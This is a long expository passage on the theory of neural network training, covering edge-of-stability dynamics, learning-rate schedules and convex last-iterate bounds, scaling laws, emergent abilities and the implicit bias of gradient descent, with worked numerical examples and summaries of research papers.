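In the equation, a larger learning rate η moves the weights faster but also confines them to a smaller region, where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The equation also accounts for the uneven loss curve. The loss never rises along the central flow, but the measured loss is about σ²/η higher on average because the flow runs along the valley floor while the actual weights are on the valley's sides. Averaging the weights over recent steps, or lowering the learning rate, removes much of this excess.

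Cohen and colleagues tested the flow on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and the sequence model Mamba, using a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. In the vision transformer at η = 0.01, one direction reached the limit around step 2,900 and a second around step 3,600. Once three directions were at the limit, the oscillations looked erratic, but the flow still predicted their average squared size along each direction. The real weights generally stayed close to the flow, and the network's predictions on individual examples generally matched those made with the flow's weights. Matching weights and individual predictions is a much stricter test than matching a loss curve, which many wrong theories could do.

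The flow matches gradient descent's path less closely at larger learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with ReLUs or other functions with kinks. The match is also often worse with the loss used for language models than with squared error. Computing the flow takes so much computation that it is feasible only for small networks on small datasets, so nobody has checked the match at the scale of a modern language model.

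Three steps in the derivation are not rigorous. It averages over the oscillations without defining the average exactly, assuming that they are much faster than everything else. It drops the terms beyond third order. And it relies on experiments to establish that the sharpness stays at the limit.

Later work by Berthier has filled some of these gaps. He considers a valley whose floor slopes much more gently than its walls, by a factor ε. The weights cross the valley at every step. The cycle of rising and falling sharpness takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and progress along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε. For ε = 0.0001, these are roughly 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε shrinks, gradient descent approaches the central flow. Berthier calls this a conjecture with strong supporting evidence, and he still has to assume that the sharpness of the limiting path stays at or below 2/η. Both this assumption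 and the flow fail in some artificial examples.

The central flow also leaves out the cycles. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) adds an equation for the size of the oscillation, which reproduces the overshoot when the sharpness first reaches the limit. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives both kinds of flow from one function of two consecutive sets of weights, and extends them to momentum and Adam. In the paper's experiments, which include a small network trained with AdamW, the flows tracked the real run into the edge of stability and beyond.

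### Random batches

Developers of large models train on random batches, which usually makes the sharpness level off below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that does reach 2/η, which they call batch sharpness. It is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the ordinary sharpness stops lower. Let ν be the variance of the batch noise along the sharpest direction. Each step adds about η²ν to the average of x², so the noise keeps the weights oscillating even where the valley is flat enough for the oscillation to die out. But the sharpness is steady only if x² averages 2α/β, as before. The valley must therefore be flat enough to damp away what the noise adds, and the sharpness has to settle below 2/η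 by

ηβν/(4α)

With full batches, ν is zero and the gap disappears. Smaller batches are noisier, so the gap should be inversely proportional to the batch size.

Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200:

| Network and batch | Final sharpness |
| --- | --- |
| Fully connected, all 5,000 images | 207.8 |
| Fully connected, 1,000 images | 207.4 |
| Fully connected, 50 images | 190.8 |
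| Convolutional, all 5,000 images | 202 |
| Convolutional, 50 images | 131 |

For the fully connected network, the gap to the full-batch value shrank as the batch size to the power −1.27, where the theory predicts −1. From the gap of 17 at 50 images, the theory predicts a gap of 0.85 at 1,000, but the measured gap was 0.4. The gap therefore shrinks with batch size as predicted, and by roughly the predicted amount. The absolute size of the gap is a harder test, because the prediction is sensitive to how α is measured. For the comparison across batch sizes, the authors rescaled the prediction to match the measured gap at 50 images. The derivation also assumes a single oscillating direction and limited noise, so it is less secure than the full-batch account.

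### Flat solutions and performance on new data

If large steps and small batches keep the sharpness down, they steer training toward flatter solutions. Many researchers have hoped that this also explains why trained networks do well on new data. An early argument, from 1997, was that a flat solution is simpler because its weights need less precision and so can be described with fewer digits.

In *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024), Wang and Roberts studied how instability leads gradient descent to flatter regions. Their smallest model has the loss (ab)² and starts at a = −0.1, b = 10. The sharpness there is about 200, so training is stable only if the learning rate η is below 0.01. At η = 0.001 the run stops almost where it began, with b still near 10. At η = 0.013 it can come to rest only where the sharpness is below 154, so b has to shrink. The sharpest direction turns towards the steeper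 weight, a, when η is below the stability limit, and away from it when η is above. Wang and Roberts saw similar rotations in a network trained on pictures of clothing, and the rotation reversed when they cut the learning rate to a fifth of its value during an unstable phase. They conjecture that rotation lets training explore flatter regions.

In the 2024 paper's experiments, higher learning rates improved performance on new data only above the stability limit, and a high rate early in the run still helped after it was lowered. A later version, *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent* (Wang and Roberts, 2025), states directly that instabilities cause gradient descent to favour flatter solutions. It was published in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2026. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* presents rotation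 as a concrete mechanism that helps explain good performance on new data. The 2024 paper made more cautious claims. It reported that the small model returns to stability smoothly while real networks do so abruptly, and that the amount of rotation sometimes predicted performance better than sharpness did.

A well-known objection, which Wang and Roberts credit to Dinh and colleagues (2017), is that rescaling the weights can change the sharpness without changing what the network computes. In the two-weight model of the first section, for example, any pair with ab = 3 is a solution, and its sharpness is 4(a² + b²).

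| a | b | Prediction for input x | Sharpness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.73 | 1.73 | 3x | 24 |
| 1 | 3 | 3x | 40 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 3x | 3,600 |

All three give the same answer to every input, so their sharpness cannot determine how well they do on new data. ReLU networks allow the same kind of rescaling.

The objection rules out sharpness as a general measure of quality, but it applies less strongly to comparisons between networks that started from similar weights. Gradient descent does not rescale layers arbitrarily, and at η = 0.05 it could not settle on the third solution. Wang and Roberts cite a large comparison from 2019 in which sharpness was still a useful indicator. Damian and colleagues also found that full-batch gradient descent did better on new data at larger learning rates. But the learning rate affects much besides sharpness, so such a correlation does not show that flatness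 causes the better performance.

Theory gives only qualified support to the idea that flatness improves performance on new data. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* proves upper and lower bounds on the error of flat solutions in networks with one hidden layer. The guarantees from flatness weaken rapidly as the number of inputs grows, and images and text have very many inputs. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues solved a model in which training with random batches favours small gradient fluctuations and has no built-in tendency towards flatness. In their model, the data alone determine the final sharpness, and training can make the solution flatter or sharper. The tendency towards flat solutions at high learning rates seems well established, but its role in performance on new data does not.

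### Why the sharpness rises

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but not why it rises to that value. Damian and colleagues assume this rise in their theorem. Cohen expects self-stabilisation wherever gradient descent reaches the limit, but he calls the rise the signature property of deep learning.

In the two-weight model, sharpness rises from 8 to 24 when training starts from a = b = 1, because both weights have to grow for their product to reach 3, and larger weights make the loss more curved. But when training starts from a = 1, b = 4 and takes small steps, the product has to shrink, and sharpness falls from about 70 to 65. An explanation for real networks would have to show why their training so often resembles the first case.

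*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that sharpening is stronger with more training data, deeper networks and larger batches. In the 2021 experiments, there was less sharpening in wide networks and on easy tasks. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness of one very small classifier rises at every step until it passes 2/η, provided the starting weights lie in a certain range. In that case, some examples move closer to the boundary between the two classes, where the logistic loss is most curved. Wang and Roberts, however, found no clear sharpening force during the unstable phases they studied.

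Central flows cannot settle the question, because they take the loss as given and use no facts about networks. For the same reason, they don't show which layers cause the sharpening or what a network learns differently when large steps limit its sharpness, though they predict where the weights go.

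## Measurements of language-model training runs

Central flows take too much computation to use on language models, so researchers more often compare theory with the loss curve. A bound for convex functions reproduces much of that curve's shape, even though a language model's loss is not convex.

### Learning-rate schedules

A learning-rate schedule consists of a peak rate and a shape. Schedules for language models usually begin with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from near zero to the peak. After that, the common shapes are:

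- constant: the rate stays at the peak
- cosine: the rate follows half a cosine wave down to zero or to a tenth of the peak, falling fastest in the middle
- linear decay: the rate falls to zero in a straight line
- warmup-stable-decay: the rate stays at the peak for most of the run and falls to zero over roughly the last tenth or fifth, called the cooldown

Cosine and linear decay require developers to fix the length of the run in advance. With warmup-stable-decay, they can keep training at the peak learning rate and start a cooldown whenever they want a finished model. The loss falls slowly at the peak rate and drops abruptly once the cooldown starts, so a theory of schedules has to account for that drop.

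The choice of learning-rate schedule makes a large difference. *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements* (Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2023) compared schedules on ten deep learning problems. An image classifier misclassified 33.0% of its test images when the rate stayed constant after warmup, but 23.1% with linear decay. Linear decay was the best standard schedule overall, ahead of cosine.

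### A bound for the last weights

The bound DG/√T from the section on convex problems applies to the average of all the weights visited, but developers normally keep the last weights. Defazio and colleagues proved a bound for the last weights that holds for any schedule. As before, the loss is convex, the run starts at distance D from a minimum, and the mean squared length of the batch gradient is at most G². Let ηₖ be the learning rate at step k, Sₖ the sum of the rates from step k to the end, and Qₖ the sum of their squares. After T steps, the expected excess loss is at most

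D²/(2S₁) + G²Q₁/(2S₁) + (G²/2) Σ (ηₖ/Sₖ₊₁)(Qₖ/Sₖ)

where Σ adds up the products for k from 1 to T − 1.

The distance term, D²/(2S₁), shrinks as the rates add up, because the weights can move further towards the minimum. The noise term, G²Q₁/(2S₁), grows with the size of the steps. At a constant rate the two terms are D²/(2ηT) and ηG²/2, and their sum is the earlier bound for averaged weights.

The sum is the extra term that comes from keeping the last weights instead of the average. The ratio ηₖ/Sₖ₊₁ compares one step with all the later steps combined. It is large near the end, where few steps remain to correct a bad one. Qₖ/Sₖ is an average of the remaining learning rates, weighted towards the larger ones. At a constant rate, this average stays at η while the ratios rise from 1/(T − 1) to ½ and 1. The ratios add up to about the logarithm of T, or 9.8 for 10,000 steps. With linear decay,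 the average of the remaining rates shrinks as fast as the ratio grows, so every step contributes about the same amount and the sum has no logarithmic factor.

Schaipp and colleagues and Bu and colleagues worked out the bound for particular schedules. With D = G = 1, 10,000 steps and no warmup, their formulas give:

| Schedule | Best peak rate | Bound on the final excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.0030 | 0.033 |
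| Warmup-stable-decay, cooldown over the last fifth | 0.0051 | 0.022 |
| Cosine | 0.0097 | 0.021 |
| Linear decay | 0.0100 | 0.020 |

In the run with a cooldown, the bound is 0.039 after 8,000 steps at the peak rate. Another 2,000 steps at that rate would lower it only to 0.037, but the cooldown lowers it to 0.022. The bound drops suddenly, as real loss curves do, although nothing in it refers to neural networks.

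Defazio and colleagues explain linear decay as a substitute for averaging. In an average of all the weights visited, a gradient from halfway through the run affects only half of the points, so it counts half as much as the first gradient. Linear decay has the same effect because it halves the step size by that point. They proved separately that linear decay guarantees DG/√T, which is 0.010 in the example. The general bound is therefore twice as large as necessary for that schedule. *Exact Last-Iterate Bounds and Optimal Stepsizes for Proximal Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that linear decay attains the same leading constant for a wider class of convex problems, and that no schedule fixed in advance can improve on this constant in long runs.

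### Comparisons with real runs

Schaipp and colleagues compared the bound with loss curves from a language model with 210 million parameters, trained with AdamW under cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules of several lengths. The bound and the loss curves had very similar shapes, including the drop during cooldown. A standard bound that does not single out the last weights did not resemble the measured curves. The drop also appeared in a convex problem with only two variables, so it requires neither a neural network nor a non-convex loss. It does seem to require gradients that stay large, since the drop in the bound was no longer clearly visible when they assumed that the gradients shrink to zero.

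A similar shape is weak evidence on its own, but the bound also gives a prediction with no fitted parameters. D and G change the best peak rate by the same factor for every schedule, so the ratio between two schedules' best rates depends only on their shapes. Going from a 20% cooldown to linear decay should roughly double the best rate, from 0.0051 to 0.0100 in the table. Schaipp and colleagues measured such ratios on a model with 124 million parameters, and the ratios matched the theory almost perfectly across a range of cooldown lengths.

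They also used the bound to plan how to extend a run. If developers tune the learning rate for 50,000 steps and then decide to train for 100,000, the bound implies that they should multiply the rate by 0.525 for the additional steps. This lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate, a gain that would otherwise have taken about 6% more training.

Bu and colleagues tested the bound on more kinds of training. They fitted D, G and the lowest reachable loss to half of a run's steps, then predicted the loss for the other half. R², the share of the curve's variation that the formula accounts for, was at least 0.95 for an image classifier trained with plain stochastic gradient descent or AdamW, and for a small language model trained with AdamW or a version of Muon.

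If the peak learning rate is proportional to 1/√T, the bound on the final loss is a straight line when plotted against 1/√T. Bu and colleagues extrapolated this line for a language model with 0.1 billion parameters to runs about 80 times as long. They then used the learning rate found on this model to train one with 7 billion parameters, and its final losses also lay on a straight line. Their formula gives each model size its own slope and intercept, so the result for the larger model is mainly a test of the learning rate and the straight-line form, and less a prediction of its loss from the smaller model's.

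In *ScheduleFree+*, Defazio (2026) extrapolated a single long run trained with Schedule-Free, a method that replaces the falling learning rate with averaging. An ordinary optimiser moves one set of weights, z, and the running average of z forms a second set, x, which becomes the finished model. Plain averaging works very poorly for neural networks, so Schedule-Free computes each gradient at a point between the two, typically 0.1z + 0.9x. The learning rate needs a warmup but no decay, so developers can stop training at any time.

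The convex guarantee for averaged weights shrinks like 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far. Defazio therefore fitted

loss = a/√(t + b) + c

to a model with 500 million parameters that trained on 500 billion tokens. The fit used only the stretch from 5% to 15% of the run, and its prediction for the remaining 85% was nearly identical to the measured curve. This was a substantial extrapolation. If b is small, the formula implies that 61% of the excess over c at the 15% mark disappears by the end.

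Schedule-Free was most useful in long runs. With 1,000 training tokens per parameter, it reached the same loss as linear decay in 31% less training time, but with 20 to 100 tokens per parameter it had no general advantage in final loss.

### What a good fit shows

So many successful predictions are unlikely to be a coincidence, but they do not establish that language-model training is effectively convex. Bu and colleagues state that they do not use D and G in their original sense, because the theorem covers plain gradient steps, not AdamW or Muon, and because both constants are hard to derive for a real network. They fit the constants instead, so the formula is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the loss.

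The fits also leave out early training. Bu and colleagues found that the straight line held only for runs longer than about 2,500 steps, and they don't know how to predict when convex-like behaviour begins. When a model severely overfits its training data, their formula still predicts the training loss but not the test loss.

One of their tables shows that the fitted constants can lose their original meaning. They refitted runs from an earlier study of scaling, grouped by model size, and the straight line matched every group with an R² of at least 0.978. The intercept should be the loss that a model of that size approaches with unlimited training, so it should fall as models grow. Yet it is 2.016 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 2.053 for one with 12.6 billion. The fit for the larger model uses only three runs, which is very few for estimating two constants.

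Even an R² of 0.95 allows a typical error of 22% of the curve's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.2, the error is about 0.045, more than four times the gain of 0.01 that Schaipp and colleagues obtained by adjusting the learning rate.

*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives another formula that fits well. It treats the loss as depending mainly on the sum of the learning rates so far, as it would in gradient flow, and then subtracts a correction for each reduction in the rate. With its seven constants fitted to at most three runs, the formula accurately predicted loss curves for other schedules. The schedule with the lowest predicted loss also beat the cosine schedule in a real run.

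Luo and colleagues show that their formula can arise from quadratic losses whose curvatures and noise follow power laws. The formula's exponents are free, whereas the last-iterate bound implies an exponent of ½. Two different idealisations can therefore produce much the same curves, and a good fit does not show which one describes the cause. The bound also implies that the best peak learning rate falls like 1/√T, but Bu and colleagues cite measurements from other groups in which the exponent ranges from 0 to 0.70.

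Convex theory does not give a single best schedule either. Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues calculated the best schedule for one linear regression problem in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026). That schedule has no warmup, stays high and nearly flat for most of the run, and falls sharply at the end. But linear decay has the best worst-case guarantee across convex functions.

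Naganuma and colleagues then searched for the best schedules for a small image network and a language model with 8 million parameters, using more than 11 million training runs. The best schedules had a warmup lasting 10–30% of the run and a gentler decay. Warmup appeared even in a family of schedule shapes that did not require it. They advise "extreme caution" in applying convex principles to deep learning, particularly early and midway through training. Their networks mostly trained for no more than 1,600 steps, so the exact proportions may not apply to large runs.

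The last-iterate bound can produce a warmup if one inserts gradient lengths measured in an earlier run, because the best learning rate is lower where gradients are longer. But the theory does not explain those lengths. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) attributes the need for warmup to high curvature early in training. In its experiments, very short warmups consistently led to loss spikes and plateaus.

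The bound also leaves out the order of the data. Developers often introduce smaller, more valuable datasets late in training. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compares ways of adding a fixed amount of mathematical text to the last stage of a run. Mixing the text in early gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it for the end if the learning rate decayed throughout that stage, but a higher loss if the rate was constant. The bound contains only learning rates, gradient lengths and a starting distance, so it cannot account for this reversal.

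### River valleys

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) explains the cooldown by describing the loss as a valley with steep sides and a river that runs gently downhill along the floor. At a high learning rate, the weights travel quickly downstream, but noise from random batches keeps them bouncing between the sides. The measured loss includes their height above the river, which hides some of their progress. When the cooldown lowers the learning rate, the weights settle towards the river and the loss drops.

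If the loss across a steep direction of the valley is ½λy², and each batch adds an error of variance σ² to the slope, then a step with learning rate η multiplies y by 1 − ηλ and adds noise of variance η²σ². When ηλ is small, these two effects balance once the average of y² is about ησ²/(2λ). The noise therefore adds about ησ²/4 to the average loss in each steep direction. This amount is proportional to the learning rate and does not depend on the curvature λ.

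Cutting the learning rate to a tenth eventually removes 90% of this extra loss, but also makes progress downstream ten times slower. It therefore makes sense to keep the rate high for most of the run and lower it near the end. Measurements by Luo and colleagues agree with this. Among runs with the same total learning rate, the benefit of decay was roughly proportional to the reduction in the rate. After an abrupt cut, the loss fell gradually, as it would if the weights needed time to slide down the sides.

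How long the weights take to settle depends on the curvature of the loss. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) develops a related idea, deriving the best shape for learning-rate decay from how the effect of gradient noise fades during training.

The river valley and the convex bound can be compatible explanations, because a valley can be convex. The function ½(x² + 100y²) from the section on convex problems is convex and forms a valley with a gently sloping floor. Defazio makes the same point about river valleys in general. The drop during cooldown therefore cannot show whether the real valley is convex or winds through more complicated terrain.

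### The edge of stability in language models

A training run can be at the edge of stability and still follow the last-iterate bound. Training there conflicts with convergence proofs that limit the curvature, but this bound has no such limit. It even covers |w|, on which gradient descent with a fixed step size can oscillate forever. Oscillation also keeps the gradients from shrinking, and Schaipp and colleagues saw a clear drop during cooldown when the gradients did not shrink.

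Measurements confirm that language models often train at the stability limit. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) tracked sharpness in runs with AdamW and a warmup-stable-decay schedule, after rescaling the weights as Adam does. Warmup lowered the sharpness, which then stayed at the stability limit while the learning rate was constant and rose again when the falling learning rate raised that limit.

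For larger models, Kalra and colleagues used a measure that needed less computation. They searched along the direction of the next update for the smallest step that would raise the loss, which took only five or six forward passes. With this method they found rising sharpness in OLMo-2, a family of openly published language models, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints (saved sets of weights) from more than 100 training runs of models with up to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected it for negative curvature, and simulated further training at several learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation was close to diverging at the learning rate actually used, while real training remained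 stable. The simulation was not close to diverging after a sufficiently large cut in the learning rate, or when batches were small.

The correction was necessary because Cai and colleagues consistently found negative curvature, which means that the loss is not convex even close to the current weights. After warmup, the negative curvature was at most a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. However, the bound only requires the tangent inequality to hold between the points that the run visits and between each of them and the minimum, not convexity everywhere. Weak negative curvature does not determine whether that inequality holds, because the run may move very little in the directions that curve downward.

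### Scaling laws and transfer across widths

Developers also need to decide how large a model to train. The Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, approximates the final loss of a model with N parameters after T steps by

L(N, T) = L₀ + A/Tᵅ + B/Nᵝ

L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited training and model size. Developers estimate the five constants from smaller runs. Computation is proportional to N × T, so they can choose the combination of N and T with the lowest predicted loss for a given computing budget. The original recommendation was about 20 tokens per parameter. Defazio considers 1,000 more representative of current practice.

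Unlike the last-iterate bound, this law was fitted to measurements, not derived from a theorem about the update rule. It also depends on the learning-rate schedule. Luo and colleagues show that it misjudges the loss partway through a cosine run, where the learning rate has not yet fallen as far as in the finished runs used for the fit.

Long extrapolations depend heavily on the exponents. Ten times as many steps reduce the training-length term to 32% of its value if α is 0.5, but only to 50% if α is 0.3. Over a short range, a different value of L₀ can offset much of this difference, so curves that give similar values for the available runs may differ for a much longer one.

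A larger model may also need a different learning rate, and searching for it at full size would take a great deal of compute. Maximal update parameterisation (μP), which Yang and colleagues presented as a tuning method in 2022, addresses the effect of width. If a hidden unit has n inputs of typical size 1, Adam's first step moves each of its weights by about the learning rate, η. On a single example, these changes all push the unit's output in the same direction, so the output changes by about ηn. In a network ten times as wide, the same learning rate would cause a change ten times as large.

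μP makes the learning rate for hidden layers inversely proportional to their width and scales the starting weights and output layer to match. Each step then changes the activations by a similar amount at every width, so developers can tune the rate on a narrow model and use it for a wide one. The same scaling keeps very wide networks out of the lazy regime.

μP does not solve the problem of training length. Bu and colleagues note that the 2022 paper listed length among the quantities across which the best rate transfers, but later measurements contradict this. So does the convex bound.

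### From loss to abilities

Even an accurate forecast of the loss may not reveal which tasks a model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. In one of the paper's examples, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, where the score jumped.

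Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and it earns a point only if all ten are right:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Whole answer correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
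| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

A model in the top row would probably score zero on a 100-question test, even though it may be improving steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the jumps in their GPT-3 results largely became smooth improvement.

This explains some apparent discontinuities, although the models in the upper rows are still of little use to someone who needs the complete answer. It does not make abilities easy to forecast, because a forecast requires an accurate probability for the particular task. Mistaking 0.90 for 0.95 raises the expected score from 35% to 60%.

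The overall loss does not determine that probability, because it can fall smoothly even when one ability changes abruptly. If arithmetic accounts for one in 10,000 training tokens, and the loss on those tokens suddenly falls from 2 to 0.1, the overall loss falls by only about 0.0002, far less than the errors in the fits described above.

A single training choice can also help one ability and harm another. Kalra and colleagues continued training a pretrained model on mixtures of general and mathematical data. The model did better on school mathematics when the learning rate was high enough to move the weights out of the region reached in pretraining, but better on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning when the weights stayed in that region.

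In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results and found that task performance followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. In the others, performance could worsen with scale, fluctuate or jump. Seemingly minor changes to the experimental set-up could also change the trend. Developers who can forecast a model's final loss accurately may therefore still have to train and test it to learn what it can do.

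## Experiments on which solution training finds

Weights that fit the training data equally well can give different predictions on new inputs, as with the two-input model in the first section. An overparameterised model, which has more weights than it needs to fit its training data exactly, has many such solutions. If that two-input model trains on one example with inputs 1 and 2 and target 5, every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly.

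The second weight's input is twice as large as the first's, so its slope is always twice as large and every gradient step moves it twice as far. A run from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), while a run from (3, 0) moves in the same direction and ends at (3.4, 0.8). In both cases, gradient descent reaches the perfect fit closest to its start. When the start is (0, 0), this is the least-norm solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

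| Rule and start | Weights reached | Prediction for the new input (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 |
| Adam from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |

Adam reaches a different solution because it uses a separate step size for each weight, which moves both weights equally far. Nothing in the training data indicates which of the three predictions is right.

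### Random labels

Neural networks can fit random labels, which casts doubt on a once-plausible explanation of why they perform well on new data. The explanation was that the architecture and training procedure can reach only a limited set of functions, so a good fit to the training data is unlikely to be an accident. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs with random ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fitted them perfectly without any change to its settings. As the share of random labels approached 100%, the error on new images approached 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

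Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training error and test error for all functions in a class at once, and the bound is tighter when the class is less flexible. A bound that covers every function training can reach must also cover the networks that fitted random labels, whose gap is 90 percentage points, so it is too loose to be useful for networks trained on correct labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use this argument in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* to reject the idea that training keeps the set of reachable functions small.

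Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common techniques against overfitting: weight decay, training on altered copies of the images, and randomly disabling units. Accuracy on the correct labels dropped only slightly. This leaves open the possibility that training prefers some perfect fits to others, as gradient descent does in the two-weight example.

### Margins and double descent

In classification, training can tend towards one particular classifier even when the loss has no minimum. Suppose an example of class +1 lies at (1, 0) and one of class −1 at (−3, −4). The model classifies each example by the sign of its score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the loss for each example is e⁻ᶻ, where z is the score multiplied by the label.

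With η = 0.25, the first step takes the weights from zero to (1, 1), where z is 1 for the first example and 7 for the second. Each example's effect on the next update is proportional to e⁻ᶻ, which is 0.37 for the first and 0.001 for the second. From then on, nearly all of each update comes from the first example and goes to w₁. So w₁ keeps growing while w₂ stays near 1, and the weights turn towards (1, 0), the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest example. They turn slowly, from 45° away after the first step to 11° after about 600 steps and 6° after about 88,000.

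Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin direction whenever a linear boundary can separate the classes. *Deep networks are not too complex* reports a similar result for deep networks, but shows only that gradient descent reaches a local maximum of the margin.

A preference for small weights also helps to explain double descent, a pattern Belkin and colleagues described in 2019. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as classical statistics predicts. The error peaks around the size at which the model can first fit the training data exactly, and then falls again.

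Even linear regression produces the peak. With 100 examples, independent standard normal inputs and noise of variance 1 in the targets, the noise adds p/(99 − p) to the test error of a model with p weights when p is below 99. When p is above 101, the noise adds 100/(p − 101) to the test error of the least-norm solution.

| Weights | Test error added by noise |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
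| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,100 | 0.1 |

With 100 weights, only one solution fits the data exactly, and it usually needs very large weights to match the noise. With 1,100 weights, many solutions fit exactly, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across them. It also spreads the real relationship thinly. If that relationship involves all 1,100 inputs equally, the solution recovers on average only an eleventh of each true weight. Extra weights therefore reduce the total error only if a solution with small weights suits the data.

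Sterkenburg and colleagues mention a criticism by Curth and colleagues, who recovered the classical curve for several methods by counting the effective rather than the nominal number of parameters. The analysis by Curth and colleagues does not cover deep networks.

### Training by guessing

Researchers can test whether good solutions depend on gradients by training without them. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a method they call "guess and check", which redraws all of a network's weights at random until the network classifies every training image correctly.

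According to the slides for the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the network was LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights. It had to tell apart two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs after training on 2 to 32 images. The same network can fit the training images perfectly and misclassify all 10,000 test images, so a perfect fit does not guarantee good results on new images. Yet the guessed networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the "volume hypothesis", that among all weights that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that do badly.

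Chiang and colleagues, however, compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights, and they acknowledge in their slides that SGD would otherwise look much better. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found that the SGD runs were also hampered by starting from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. With such weights, the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, so the gradients vanish and training practically stops.

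Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks per method, trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from the large starting weights | 83.6% |
| SGD from a standard start | 96.3% |

They also ran SGD on networks found by guessing, which already fitted the training images, and nearly all of them improved. Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guessing, so this benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Deeper networks did worse with guessing and the same or worse with SGD, which suggests that the architecture is responsible for the effect of depth, at least for such small training sets.

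Random guessing is impractical for larger tasks. If each additional image halves the chance that random weights fit, 16 images require about 65,000 guesses, 32 images about four billion and 300 images about 10⁹⁰. For somewhat larger samples, Chiang and colleagues used searches that change existing weights step by step without gradients. The results were similar to SGD's, but according to the slides, this does not directly support the volume hypothesis.

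Theory can go further than experiments here, but its results depend on the model. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied reconstructing a matrix from a few measurements by writing it as a product of weight matrices. With linear and some other activation functions, guessing weights at random works less well as these matrices get wider, until it is no better than ignoring the data. In a very wide linear model, the entries of a random product are almost independent, so the measured entries contain hardly any information about the rest. With linear activations, adding layers improves guessing until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. The result for wide matrices is, to their knowledge, the first proof that gradient descent can be necessary for good performance on new data.

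For ReLU networks, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a guarantee for weights drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data. Suppose that a network of width w and depth d could also explain the data, and the network in use has the larger width W and depth D. Then the test error is at most of the order of

wdWD/n

for n examples, apart from logarithmic factors. The small network has a great many near-copies inside the large one. A unit whose outgoing weights are close to zero, for example, can have almost any incoming weights, so solutions with many idle units take up a lot of space.

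If W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights, so the guarantee becomes useful with far fewer examples than weights. It still weakens as W grows, and it requires a small network that explains the data. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is of the order of Wε, so at a width of 1,000 it is useful only if well under one label in a thousand is wrong.

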